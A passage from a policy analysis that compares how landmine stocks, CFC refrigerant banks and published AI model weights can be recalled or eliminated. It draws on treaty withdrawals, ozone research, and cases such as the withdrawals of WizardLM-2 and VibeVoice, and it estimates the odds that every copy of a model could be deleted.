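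Ukraine has also obtained other anti-personnel mines. The United States announced two transfers in late 2024, without disclosing types or quantities, and Human Rights Watch reports that Ukraine has produced and used new mines, including some delivered by drone. In July 2025 Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty until the war ended, arguing that Russia's invasion had fundamentally changed the circumstances in which it had joined. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines replies that the treaty bans mines "under any circumstances", allows no reservations, and has no provision for suspension. The campaign's legal argument is stronger, because a ban on a weapon of war would mean little if a war were enough to suspend it. But no member has a practical way to make a country under invasion comply. The campaign has asked Ukraine at least to account for the old mines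 still under its control and secure them, so that they don't reach the battlefield.

### Five members leave

A member can withdraw on six months' notice, unless it is in an armed conflict when the six months end. No member had withdrawn before 2025. In *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, Abramson (2026) calls the five withdrawals the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty.

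| State | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect | Stated plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Acquire new stocks |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Acquire new stocks |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Acquire and produce mines |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Produce a million, starting in 2028 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Buy almost 15 million from Polish makers |

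Finland had destroyed about a million mines by 2015. Poland had destroyed about as many by 2016, most of them before it joined the treaty. The Baltic states had only small stocks. Finland plans to make roughly as many mines as it destroyed, and Poland wants many times more than it destroyed.

All five governments gave Russia as the reason. In March 2025 the Baltic and Polish defence ministers said regional security had "fundamentally deteriorated" and their forces needed freedom to choose their weapons. Finland's prime minister said his country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to prepare for changes. Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk said Poland aimed to be able to mine its borders within 48 hours of a threat, according to Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations*.

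Statements by their own armed forces weaken these governments' case for withdrawal. In January 2024 the head of Latvia's armed forces opposed withdrawal, saying that more modern weapons could do the job better, that mines work poorly against mechanised troops, and that guarding minefields around the clock would tie up people in peacetime. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could meet its military objectives without leaving the treaty. The Finnish Defence Forces had said in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, that they didn't regard anti-personnel mines as a critical capability. Military advice can change, and Finland completed a new review in March 2025 but did not publish it.

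When Landmine Monitor published its 2026 edition, Tamar Gabelnick, director of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, argued that the governments mainly wanted to show voters they were doing something. She asked how mines could protect anyone from drones. They can't, but the war in Ukraine also involves infantry assaults, and the country's president called American mines essential for stopping them. Her wider point, that the money would be better spent on high-tech equipment, is easier to defend and is close to what the Latvian commander had said.

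Critics have a stronger argument about the harm to civilians. Mark Hiznay, an editor of Landmine Monitor (2025), pointed out that the five states gave up their obligations within months, while clearing the mines they might lay could take decades. Even if the governments laid mines only in response to a Russian attack, people would have to live with the minefields after the war, as they now do in Syria, where mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 1,602 people in 2025.

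### What it takes to rebuild a stock

Leaving the treaty does not bring back the mines that Finland and Poland destroyed, so each government has to pay for new ones and wait for factories to make them. Under its present plan, Finland will begin production about two years after leaving the treaty. Until then, it has little more than the mines it kept for training.

Poland may be much quicker. It could start producing mines as early as the end of 2026, according to Landmine Monitor's 2026 edition, as reported in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). That would be about ten months after its withdrawal took effect.

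Part of the explanation is that the treaty never covered anti-vehicle mines, so Polish companies could go on making them. Jarosław Zakrzewski, chief executive of one such company, Belma in Bydgoszcz, was interviewed in July 2026 for Geekweek Interia's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony*. He said Belma had 75 years of experience with mines, fuzes and explosive charges for the Polish army, had increased its capacity for anti-tank products 35-fold, and made its own components. Zakrzewski was hoping to win the anti-personnel contract, so he had a reason to make Belma sound ready. Still, a company that has trained staff and production lines for one kind of mine does not have to start from nothing to make another.

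Rebuilding can be faster still when the design is crude. In December 2024 a Ukrainian group said it was collecting parts for 10,000 drone-dropped mines. It said fighters from Aidar, a Ukrainian military unit, had already begun making such mines with 3D printers in their own workshop. These claims come from the group's social media posts and may be exaggerated, but if they are roughly right, a country that urgently needs simple mines can start making them without waiting for a munitions factory.

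Destroying a stock therefore delays rearmament without ruling it out, and the length of the delay depends largely on which skills and factories survive. The delay is still valuable because it gives neighbours and critics time to respond, as it did when Poland and Finland had to get parliamentary approval, give six months' notice and find manufacturers. By contrast, someone who deletes a published AI model and then changes their mind only has to find and download another copy.

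## Leaving stocks in use and ending production: CFCs in old equipment

When governments ended the production of CFCs but left the gas in old equipment, they in effect chose to let it leak out. They avoided having to collect gas from millions of homes, but the leaks have warmed the climate considerably and will probably delay the recovery of the ozone layer by several years.

### Why the treaty controls supply and ignores leaks

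Each year members report how much of each chemical they make, import and export. Walter-Terrinoni, Daniel and colleagues point out in *A new production-based model for estimating emissions and banks of ODSs* (ozone-depleting substances, which include CFCs) that members do not report emissions and the Protocol does not limit them. According to NRDC, an American environmental group, the treaty concentrated on supply, and people assumed that the chemicals already in use would eventually leak out.

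That was true of most early uses. In the 1970s manufacturers put most CFCs into spray cans, spray foam and solvents, which released them almost at once, so a limit on production was nearly a limit on emissions. As those uses ended, more of the gas went into refrigerators, air conditioners and insulation, which are designed to hold it in. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* estimates that up to 90 per cent of CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two main CFCs, went into these banks in the 1990s, by which time the treaty's basic design was settled.

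Supply was also much easier to control. A government can license a chemical plant or check a shipment at customs, but it can't easily inspect every kitchen. Most holders were using the gas for something they needed, and requiring them to surrender it would have meant replacing working appliances or pulling insulation out of walls.

A technician first draws the refrigerant out of the appliance into a cylinder. Someone then has to gather the small amounts from different appliances, test them and store them. A specialist firm can clean the purer gas for reuse. The rest goes to an incinerator, a cement kiln or a plasma arc, which breaks it down at very high temperature. The Protocol requires these methods to destroy at least 99.99 per cent of the gas.

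Foam is harder because the gas sits in closed cells throughout the material. Cement kilns can burn foam whole, but a demolition crew first has to separate it from the building. If the foam goes to a landfill, burying it carefully instead of shredding it allows some of the gas to degrade in the soil.

Halons, the gases in some fire extinguishers, are among the easier chemicals to recover because they stay in the cylinder until someone sets it off or it leaks. Italy recovered 90 per cent of its halon stock by making the companies that sold the alternatives pay for destruction. A stock can also be worth keeping. Civil aviation still uses halon 1301, which governments discussed at a treaty meeting in July 2026, according to IISD's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). TEAP (2026), the Protocol's technical panel, covers how much halon is available and where the banks are. While recovered halon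 lasts, airlines can meet a safety need without anyone restarting production.

### Estimating a bank that nobody declares

One method of inferring a bank's size is subtraction. Whatever people have made and not yet released must still be in equipment, foams or storage:

*bank = cumulative production − cumulative emissions*

Production comes from industry and government reports. Scientists work out emissions from measurements of the air, using this formula for each year:

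*emissions = A × (C₂ − C₁ × e^(−1/L))*

C₁ and C₂ are the concentrations of the gas at the start and end of the year. L is its atmospheric lifetime in years, and A converts concentration into tonnes. The term with the exponent gives the concentration that would remain at the end of the year if nobody released any more gas. If the measured concentration is higher, the difference must come from new emissions.

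The method's weakness is that it subtracts one very large number from another. If factories made 100 units of gas and 90 have escaped, the bank is 10. If factories really made 105, the bank is 15, so a 5 per cent error in production changes the bank by 50 per cent.

The real figures for CFC-11 follow almost exactly this pattern. Raising reported production by 5 per cent makes the estimated bank in 2011 about 50 per cent larger, and raising it by 10 per cent roughly doubles the bank. The assumed atmospheric lifetime of the gas matters even more, because a shorter lifetime implies larger past emissions and so less gas left in the equipment. With a lifetime of 45 years, the bank would have been empty by 2010, but with an average of about 63 years, it would still have held close to a million tonnes.

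The other method is to count equipment. Researchers start with sales of each kind of product, estimate how much gas went into it, and apply a leak rate year by year:

*bank this year = bank last year × (1 − leak rate) + new production × (1 − share lost at once)*

Aerosols release all their CFCs within about two years. Cooling equipment without a factory-sealed circuit loses 10 to 20 per cent a year, and some foams lose as little as 2 per cent. This method avoids relying on a small difference between large totals, but it requires sales surveys and assumed leak rates. The people who made the estimates used atmospheric measurements only as a rough check.

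A detailed count published in 2005 found much larger banks than the official ozone assessment had obtained by subtraction. Later assessments started from the counted bank for 2008, then added reported production and subtracted emissions for each later year. This removed the errors from earlier decades, but new ones have accumulated since.

In 2020 Megan Lickley of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and her colleagues combined the methods in *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions*. They used a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and gives more weight to those that fit the evidence. The unknowns were production, the share lost immediately and the annual leak rate. For each combination of values, the model ran the equipment count forward and calculated the resulting emissions, which the team compared with emissions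 derived from air measurements. Closer matches got more weight in the final estimate, which was a range of bank sizes consistent with both kinds of evidence.

The team concluded that factories had probably made 13 per cent more CFC-11 between 1955 and 2016 than earlier assessments assumed. It also found that a substantial bank of CFC-12 probably remained, although the 2018 official assessment had treated it as exhausted. Leaks from the CFC-11 bank could explain emissions of that gas until 2012 but not the rise afterwards, which pointed to illegal production.

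The team's later work shows how unsettled these numbers are. The team took atmospheric lifetimes from other studies for its 2020 estimates. In 2021 it estimated lifetimes and banks together, and found lifetimes somewhat shorter than the standard average from atmospheric models. In 2022, *Bayesian assessment of chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), hydrochlorofluorocarbon (HCFC) and halon banks*, by Lickley, Daniel and colleagues, extended the method to ten chemicals, including HCFCs, the less damaging gases that first replaced CFCs. The team again assumed the standard lifetimes, and acknowledges that this could bias the results.

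For eight of the ten chemicals, they inferred that production had been higher than reported, from 9 per cent higher for CFC-12 to 50 per cent higher for one of the halons. Some of the difference may be gas that leaked inside the factories before anyone measured it. The team also tried assuming that owners dismantle all equipment of a given type at the same age. This raised their estimate of the 2020 bank of CFC-11 by about 25 per cent and lowered its estimated annual leak rate from 3 per cent to 2 per cent.

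In 2025 Walter-Terrinoni and colleagues returned to counting, but in much more detail. They applied their model to HCFC-141b, which manufacturers introduced to blow foam as CFC-11 was phased out. Its production record is nearly complete, so it makes a good test. The model follows the gas region by region from the factory through installation, use and demolition to the landfill. It doesn't use atmospheric measurements, so those can serve as an independent check. The calculated trend was similar to the measured one from 1990 to 2017 and then diverged, so either an unreported source was growing or the model had a fault that hadn't shown up before.

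The most useful part of this work for policy is the distinction between active banks, in products still in use, and inactive banks, in products already in landfills. Inactive banks are usually harder and more expensive to recover. Walter-Terrinoni and colleagues calculate that the easily recoverable part of the HCFC-141b bank will be smaller than the total bank estimated in other recent studies. A government deciding whether to pay for recovery needs the smaller figure, which the earlier methods did not provide.

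### How a bank runs down

A bank of 1,000 tonnes that leaks at a constant 3 per cent a year, roughly the rate that Lickley and colleagues inferred for CFC-11, loses 30 tonnes in the first year. In the second year it loses 3 per cent of the remaining 970 tonnes, or 29.1 tonnes. After *n* years, 1,000 × 0.97ⁿ tonnes are left, so half the bank remains after about 23 years and a quarter after about 46.

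| Released each year | Time for the bank to halve | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (slowest foams) | 34 years | 67% |
| 3% (CFC-11 bank) | 23 years | 54% |
| 10% (cooling equipment, low end) | 7 years | 12% |
| 20% (cooling equipment, high end) | 3 years | 1% |

Each kilogram of CFCs can leak only once, so the harm a bank can still do is limited by the amount left in it. If production has ended, the problem shrinks every year even if no one acts. Running an AI model doesn't use up its weights, so if a released model becomes less useful with time, it is for some other reason.

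But a bank of CFCs shrinks mainly because the gas is escaping, which is the harm the treaty is meant to prevent. A government that waits 23 years before collecting a bank like the one in the example can recover at most half of it. If the equipment leaks quickly, the government has only a few years to act.

Real banks do not leak at the constant rates used in the table. Leak rates change as other kinds of equipment replace the old, and a scrapyard that crushes a refrigerator can release at once CFCs that would otherwise have leaked out over years. The halving times are useful mainly for comparing one kind of holder with another.

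### What the delay has cost

Researchers usually state the climate cost in tonnes of CO2-equivalent, the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming over a century. CFCs are so powerful that one tonne can equal 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide or more. In *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions*, Lickley's team compared three cases for the main CFCs:

| Case | CO2-equivalent released, 2000–2100 | Chlorine over Antarctica back to its 1980 level |
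|---|---|---|
| Leave the banks alone | 34 billion tonnes | 2080 |
| Destroy them all in 2020 | 25 billion tonnes | 2074 |
| Destroy them all in 2000 | none | 2067 |

By this estimate, about 25 billion tonnes escaped between 2000 and 2020, and another 9 billion will escape by 2100. For comparison, the European Union's pledge under the Paris climate agreement amounted to cuts of about 7 billion tonnes between 2019 and 2030. Leaving the banks alone after 2020 delays the recovery of the ozone hole by up to six years, on top of the seven already lost since 2000.

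About 1.9 million tonnes of CFC-12, which is mostly in cooling equipment, escaped between 2000 and 2020, and the team expected only about 0.3 million more by 2100. For CFC-11, which is mostly in foam, 1.2 million tonnes had escaped and 1.3 million were still to come, accounting for two-thirds of the remaining 9 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent emissions. Most of the gas that technicians could have recovered most easily has therefore escaped, and most of what remains is in walls and landfills.

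These are upper limits on what recovery could have achieved, because nobody could have destroyed every bank in a single year. The figure for 2000 is also too high because it assumes no CFC emissions after 2000, although developing countries could legally keep producing some CFCs until 2010. Part of the 25 billion tonnes therefore came from gas that wasn't in any bank in 2000.

The figure is lower at actual recovery rates. In *Evaluating Options for Sustainably Financed Action on ODS and HFC Banks*, a report for the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, Mercado and Brack (2026) estimate that even the established programmes in Australia, Japan and the EU capture only 20 to 30 per cent of refrigerant from equipment at the end of its life. If governments had achieved that for the whole bank in 2000, they would have prevented perhaps 5 to 7.5 billion tonnes of emissions. Even this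 is generous, since much of the gas leaks before that stage and foam is harder to collect than refrigerant, but the saving would still have been large.

The recovery dates are uncertain too. The World Meteorological Organization expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 elsewhere, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). In 2025, American government scientists projected that the Antarctic layer would recover in the late 2060s, according to IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025), but ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gives "by the 2070s". The six-year difference between the cases is probably more dependable than any single date, because an error in the background projection would shift all the dates together. The next official assessment is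 due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

Besides banks, another source of delay is the ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products. The treaty exempts these chemicals on the assumption that very little leaks. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, found that far more leaks than assumed. At current rates, these leaks could delay recovery by seven years, with a range of six to eleven. That estimate is for the middle latitudes, so it can't be added directly to the six years for the Antarctic.

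CFCs are now only part of the total, because manufacturers have replaced them with HCFCs and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate. Mercado and Brack compare three estimates of the combined banks in about 2022. The Climate and Ozone Protection Alliance (COPA), a group of governments, companies and campaigners, puts them at 13.4 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent. A committee of the Protocol's technical panel puts them at 16 billion, and the Environmental Investigation Agency and two other groups put them at 24 billion. The committee assumed less gas by weight than COPA but a greater warming effect, so the estimates differ in the mix of gases as well as the amount.

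COPA estimates that banks release about 1.5 billion tonnes a year, almost 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. This is about 11 per cent of COPA's estimate of the total amount in the banks, so together they are leaking much faster than CFC-11 foams. New equipment keeps adding to them. The 2016 Kigali Amendment gradually reduces the production and consumption of HFCs, but the HFC bank will probably keep growing until about 2030.

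More than 60 per cent of the gas by weight is now in developing countries, where more people are buying air conditioners and few places can collect or destroy it. Vietnam alone had about 49,000 tonnes of HCFCs and HFCs in equipment in 2024, according to an expert quoted in VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). A Vietnamese law to promote collection and recycling takes effect in March 2027.

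### Who would pay for recovery

Mercado and Brack estimate that a full programme, from collection to reuse or destruction, costs $20 to $30 per kilogram. At $25, preventing the equivalent of a tonne of carbon dioxide costs $2.50 for a typical CFC and about $17 for a typical HFC. Both are well below the price of a permit to emit a tonne in the EU's carbon market, which was about $88 in December 2025.

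The cost of destruction varies greatly with scale. In pilot projects, Türkiye paid about $2 per kilogram to have 9.2 tonnes destroyed in Poland, while Nigeria paid almost $30 per kilogram to destroy 1.5 tonnes. If programmes worldwide captured 15 to 25 per cent of the gas in discarded equipment, destruction would cost about $0.75 billion to $3 billion a year. COPA estimates $7 billion, but relies on cost data from 2009 and 2010 and assumes that nobody reuses any of the gas. In July 2026 governments asked for updated studies of destruction costs (Refindustry, 2026).

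The obvious source of money for developing countries is the Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which richer members pay into. Its pilot projects destroyed 392 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances between 2009 and 2014, a tiny fraction of what was leaking. By the end of 2025 the Fund had approved about $12 million for 128 countries to list their unwanted gas and plan its disposal. Governments won't consider a programme to pay for carrying out those plans until 2027.

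Recovery will have to compete for scarce money. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for the fund's work in 2027–2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The technical panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, as allAfrica reported during the negotiations. The previous three-year budget was $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). Most of the fund's money is meant for ending production and consumption, so recovery could easily come last. Private foundations hope to raise another $100 million for HFC reductions and sustainable cooling, according to KT Press' *Ten Years After Kigali Amendment, the Race to Deliver on Sustainable Cooling* (2026), but that covers much more than old equipment.

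A government can also charge companies that import new gas. Importers in Australia pay a levy to a scheme that pays technicians for every kilogram they return. By 2024 the scheme had collected and disposed of more than 10,000 tonnes. Norway taxes HFCs and refunds the tax when someone sends the gas for destruction. New Zealand raised its payment to technicians from NZ$25 to NZ$40 per kilogram in 2024, but recovers only 11 per cent of refrigerant from equipment at the end of its life. These schemes bring in money every year and give whoever holds the gas a reason not to release it. They work less well where most technicians have no certification and customs offices have few staff. A levy on new gas also raises nothing from a chemical that nobody may import any more, so current importers of HFCs would have to pay for the disposal of old CFCs.

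Selling carbon credits is the most disputed option. A company destroys the gas and sells credits for the avoided warming to a buyer, who counts them against its own emissions. In Ghana, the American company Tradewater destroyed just over 15 tonnes of CFC-12 from old refrigerators and generated more than 150,000 credits. Mercado and Brack argue that voluntary credits should play no part in funding recovery. Under an earlier UN scheme, factories made extra HFC-23, a waste gas, to earn credits for destroying it. Sellers also prefer the gases that earn the most credits and leave the rest to the host country. The Protocol allows a member to subtract what it destroys from its production figures, which can make room for new production.

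These objections are strong for HFCs and HCFCs, which factories still make, but weaker for CFCs in old refrigerators, because legal production of CFCs has ended and the gas would probably have leaked anyway. The buyer's own emissions may cancel the climate benefit, but the destroyed CFC-12 will never reach the ozone layer. Where a country has no other money to destroy the gas, that seems better than letting it leak, as long as inspectors can verify where it came from.

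### When leaving a stock in place is defensible

The negotiators were right not to make owners give up working refrigerators. The gas did little harm while it stayed inside, the owners were still using the refrigerators, and a requirement that nobody could enforce in millions of homes would have achieved little. The case for leaving insulating foam in place is even clearer, because it saves energy as long as it is in the wall, and ripping it out early could do more harm to the climate. Ending production also limited the total damage, which is the most important condition for exempting existing stock. An exemption is much harder to justify if people can keep adding to the stock, as they can today with HFC equipment and with model weights, which can be copied.

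It was a mistake to extend the same tolerance to equipment its owner no longer needed. A technician servicing a supermarket's cooling system, or a yard taking in old refrigerators, can capture the gas without depriving anyone of equipment they need. The EU, Japan and the United States now require recovery in both cases. The Protocol could have required it of all members in the 1990s, with money for those that couldn't afford it, and started with commercial cooling systems and halons, where one visit recovers a lot of gas. Poorer countries would have complied slowly and unevenly, but even partial recovery would have kept a good deal of CFC-12 out of the air.

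When production ended, the members could also have asked each government for a rough estimate of its bank. Such estimates would have been wrong, perhaps by half, but they would have shown which equipment held the most gas and how quickly it was leaking. Instead, the Multilateral Fund began paying for national inventories only after most of the CFC-12 had escaped.

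## Trying to recall published model weights

A government can still send technicians to collect CFCs that haven't leaked from old refrigerators, but a developer that regrets publishing a model can delete only its own copy, because it has no access to the copies on other people's disks. A strict recall would require identifying every version of the model, finding everyone who holds one, getting them all to delete it, and proving that no copies remain. OPCW inspectors verified the equivalent steps for declared chemical weapons. For published weights, people have made some progress on identifying versions and very little on the other steps.

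### Identifying the model

An exact copy of a file is easy to recognise. A standard program reduces any file to a short string of characters, called a hash, and two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. A host could keep a list of hashes for withdrawn models and automatically block any upload that matches.

This check fails as soon as someone changes the file. Altering one weight out of billions changes the hash, although the model behaves the same, and compressing a model changes nearly all of its weights. Many users compress models for ordinary reasons, such as fitting them on a laptop, so a hash would miss many copies that nobody had tried to hide.

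Developers can build sturdier identification into the model itself by putting a distinctive pattern in the weights or training the model to respond in an unusual way that a tester can look for. Researchers are also working on tests that compare two models to judge whether one derives from the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes making such marks withstand changes to the model as an open problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tools for tracing harmful models in circulation among its research priorities, so a drafter shouldn't assume that dependable ones exist.

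For now, people looking for copies of a model mostly search by name. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the AI security company 10a Labs, looked for models on Hugging Face that someone had altered to remove the developer's safeguards. The researchers searched for telltale words and went through the accounts of prolific uploaders, and found 17,727 candidate repositories (folders of files published by an account). They discarded about 30 per cent as irrelevant. For 777 of the remaining 12,360, they couldn't tell where the underlying model came from, mostly because someone had renamed a repackaged copy and left out the details. The search may also have missed copies with innocuous names and descriptions.

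### Finding the holders

A host's download counter can overstate how many people hold a model's weights, because one person or automated system can download the same file many times. People can also manipulate the count. In May 2026, a malicious repository posing as an OpenAI model recorded about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours before Hugging Face disabled access to it, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). Whoever ran the repository probably inflated the number to make it look trustworthy.

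Even an accurate download count does not identify who downloaded the model. A host can require users to log in and accept conditions before downloading, which produces a list of accounts. But an account need not carry a real name, and the list is out of date as soon as one person passes the file to another.

Many copies are also stored outside the large hosts. 10a Labs searched only Hugging Face, so it could not count copies on private machines or on the Chinese platforms ModelScope and Gitee. Some people also share models as torrents, which let downloaders fetch a file from one another's computers. Pirate Face, in *Turn AI into torrents that live forever*, advertises this method as having no single owner or point of failure.

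A treaty could require holders to declare their copies, as governments declared their shells. Companies and universities would mostly comply, though they might overlook old backups, as The Gambia overlooked 3,000 mines. The people most determined to keep a dangerous model would have the least reason to report it, and no one could tell from the declarations that their copies had been left out.

### Deleting the copies

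Microsoft's withdrawal of WizardLM-2 in April 2024 shows how little time there is to recall published weights. A research team at the company announced this family of language models on 15 April and removed the weights from Hugging Face and GitHub within hours. On Hugging Face's *WizardLM* page, the team apologised for missing toxicity testing, which its new models had to pass before release, and promised to publish the model again after completing the test.

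By then several people had downloaded the weights and re-uploaded them to the same two sites, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI, a commercial host, had also begun running the larger of the two published models for its customers. Its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* shows that the company listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", after the model Microsoft's team had started from, so anyone searching OctoAI's list for "WizardLM" would have missed it.

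People copied the larger model in an afternoon, even though its 141 billion weights take up about 280 gigabytes at two bytes each. One re-upload, *WizardLM 2 8x22B* on Hugging Face, was still online in late July 2026, more than two years after the withdrawal, and had 9,808 downloads in the previous month. Of the three models the team had announced, Microsoft could still withhold only the one with 70 billion weights, because the team had not yet uploaded it.

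WizardLM-2 is better evidence of how quickly copies spread than of what a determined recall could do. Microsoft withdrew the model over a missed procedure, without claiming that it was dangerous, and had released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and share it. The surviving copy is publicly available on a site that would presumably remove it under a court order. A more determined government could have removed more of the public copies, but it would still have had no list of the people who downloaded the model during those few hours.

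Microsoft had a more serious reason for its next withdrawal. On 25 August 2025 it released VibeVoice, a model that turns text into up to 90 minutes of natural-sounding speech. Less than two weeks later it took down the code. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) explains that the company had found people using the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose. That notice mentions only the code, but a backup notice on PyPI (2025), a site where programmers share software, says that Microsoft also deleted the largest version of the model from Hugging Face on 4 September.

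Someone had already saved the weights. The later Hugging Face collection *vibevoice-models* draws on a copy uploaded on 4 September and dates Microsoft's removal to the following day. The one-day disagreement between the two notices doesn't affect the result. Microsoft could delete the copies it controlled, but it again failed at the second step because it didn't know who else had one.

Developers could try to repair the copies instead of withdrawing them, as carmakers often do when they recall a car. A company that runs a closed model can correct it for all users at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the developer cannot make sure anyone adopts it. People who want the flaw will keep the old file, and others may never hear of the correction.

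Bans by hosts have had similar problems. Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, banned models that imitate real people, with which users had made sexual images without those people's consent. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, another large host, as 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Civitai had identified the models and deleted its copies, but the uploaders still had their own.

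Hugging Face has struggled to decide which models its rules cover. In early October 2026 it removed an altered version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, that the uploader had advertised for cyberattacks. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a month later another altered GLM-5.3 from the same account was still available to users who accepted certain conditions. Hugging Face forbids models designed for attacks, but a model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed for them. The company did not explain why it had removed one model and left others. An uploader who knows the rule can presumably avoid it by describing the model more carefully.

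### How far copies spread

10a Labs has published the most detailed count of how altered models spread on a hosting platform. Its researchers identified 3,471 original models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed repackagings of such models, about 2.4 for each original. The repackagers had mostly converted the files to run on home computers.

The number of repackaged versions varied widely around this average. Other people had repackaged one producer's 192 models about 1,800 times, or more than nine times each, compared with just under two times each for the remaining originals. One model that a company had commissioned had 73 repackaged versions. The models most in demand are therefore likely to be much harder to remove than a model with the average number of versions.

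Most repackagers are not producers themselves. The researchers counted at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 repackagers, and only 24 per cent of the producers also repackaged models. A host that closes a producer's account therefore leaves many copies with people who may never have dealt with that producer.

Repackaging is more concentrated, with three accounts publishing 52 per cent of the repackaged copies. A host could remove more than 4,000 copies by closing those accounts, but about 3,900 others would remain, as would the originals, from which anyone could make new copies. One of the three accounts, with 936 repackaged models, disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers collected their data. They write that copies persist elsewhere, which is plausible, but nobody can tell from data collected before the removal how many of those 936 models became hard to find.

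Some of these figures are uncertain. The researchers used a language model to sort the repositories and did not have people check the results, so they don't know its error rate. They also counted repositories, and two repositories can contain the same weights. But they missed every private copy, so the true number of copies is surely higher. The ratio of 2.4 can't be assumed to hold for open-weight models in general, because people who seek out altered models may be unusually keen to preserve them, and a popular official release probably has far more copies.

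### Why one surviving copy is enough

Deleting 990 of 1,000 copies of a model removes none of the capability, because any of the ten remaining holders can make new copies, whereas a state that destroys 99 per cent of its nerve agent has only 1 per cent left to use.

A recall therefore has to reach every copy. If there are *n* copies, and each has the same independent chance *p* of being found and deleted, then:

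*chance that no copy survives = pⁿ*

If each of 1,000 copies independently has a 99 per cent chance of being eliminated, the chance of eliminating them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. On average, ten copies would remain.

| Number of copies | 90% chance of deleting each | 99% chance | 99.9% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |
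| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.004% | 37% |

The table shows the chance that no copy survives. A campaign would need about a 99.93 per cent chance of deleting each copy to have an even chance of eliminating all 1,000. For the commissioned model with 73 repackaged copies, a 99 per cent chance of deleting each copy gives only a 48 per cent chance of removing them all.

The calculation treats the copies as independent, but public copies often aren't, because a host that closes an account removes everything in it at once. If all 1,000 copies were in 20 accounts, and the host had a 99 per cent chance of finding and closing each account, the chance of removing every copy would rise to 82 per cent. This is the best argument for concentrating on large hosts and accounts. It applies only while nobody has downloaded a copy to a private disk, which the host can't erase.

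It also assumes that every copy is equally easy to find. Any difference between copies makes a complete recall less likely, as long as the outcomes are independent and the average chance of deletion stays the same. In an extreme case, authorities are certain to delete 990 copies and certain to miss ten that their holders have hidden. The average chance of deletion is still 99 per cent, but a complete recall is impossible.

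Finally, the formula leaves out new copying during the campaign. If ten copies survive and their number doubles seven times, there are 1,280, more than when the campaign began. The campaign would have to delete copies faster than people made them and keep doing so until none remained.

Deleting some copies of a model's weights could slightly reduce the capability that remains available, but only if authorities happened to remove every good copy and miss only poor ones, which they would have little control over. If only a heavily compressed copy survives, its holder can reproduce that version but not the original, which may have worked somewhat better. An incomplete download may not run at all.

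Recall is much more realistic when few copies exist and the developer knows who has them. A developer might give the weights to five outside testers under contract before deciding whether to publish. If it had a 99 per cent chance of getting each tester to delete its copy, it would have a 95 per cent chance of getting all five to do so. It could also visit any tester that failed to respond. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes staged release, in which a developer gives access to progressively larger groups, as a way to find problems early. It also gives the developer a period in which it can still recall the weights.

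Recall can fail even when few copies exist. A thief who steals a model's weights may hold the only copy outside the company, but will almost certainly not delete it on request.

### Proving that none remain

Inspectors at a chemical weapons plant can work out how much remains by subtracting what they see destroyed from a declared total. This is impossible for a published model because nobody knows how many copies exist. A thousand certificates of deletion would show that people had deleted a thousand copies, but not whether that was all of them or one in ten.

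Inspectors could confirm some individual deletions, for example by watching a company overwrite an entire disk and then checking that nothing of the model was left on it. But the company could have another copy in a backup, on a rented server or on a memory stick. To rule this out, inspectors would have to search every device that the company or its staff could have used, and no government would let foreign inspectors do that.

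Searching the internet gives weaker evidence. If nobody can find a model on any public host for a year, there are probably few public copies left. But a strict removal campaign also encourages anyone who still has a copy to hide it, so searches would find less whether people had deleted the model or hidden it.

In Syria, inspectors used gaps in the government's declaration to work out where to look. Copying a file usually leaves no such gap, because the original stays in place.

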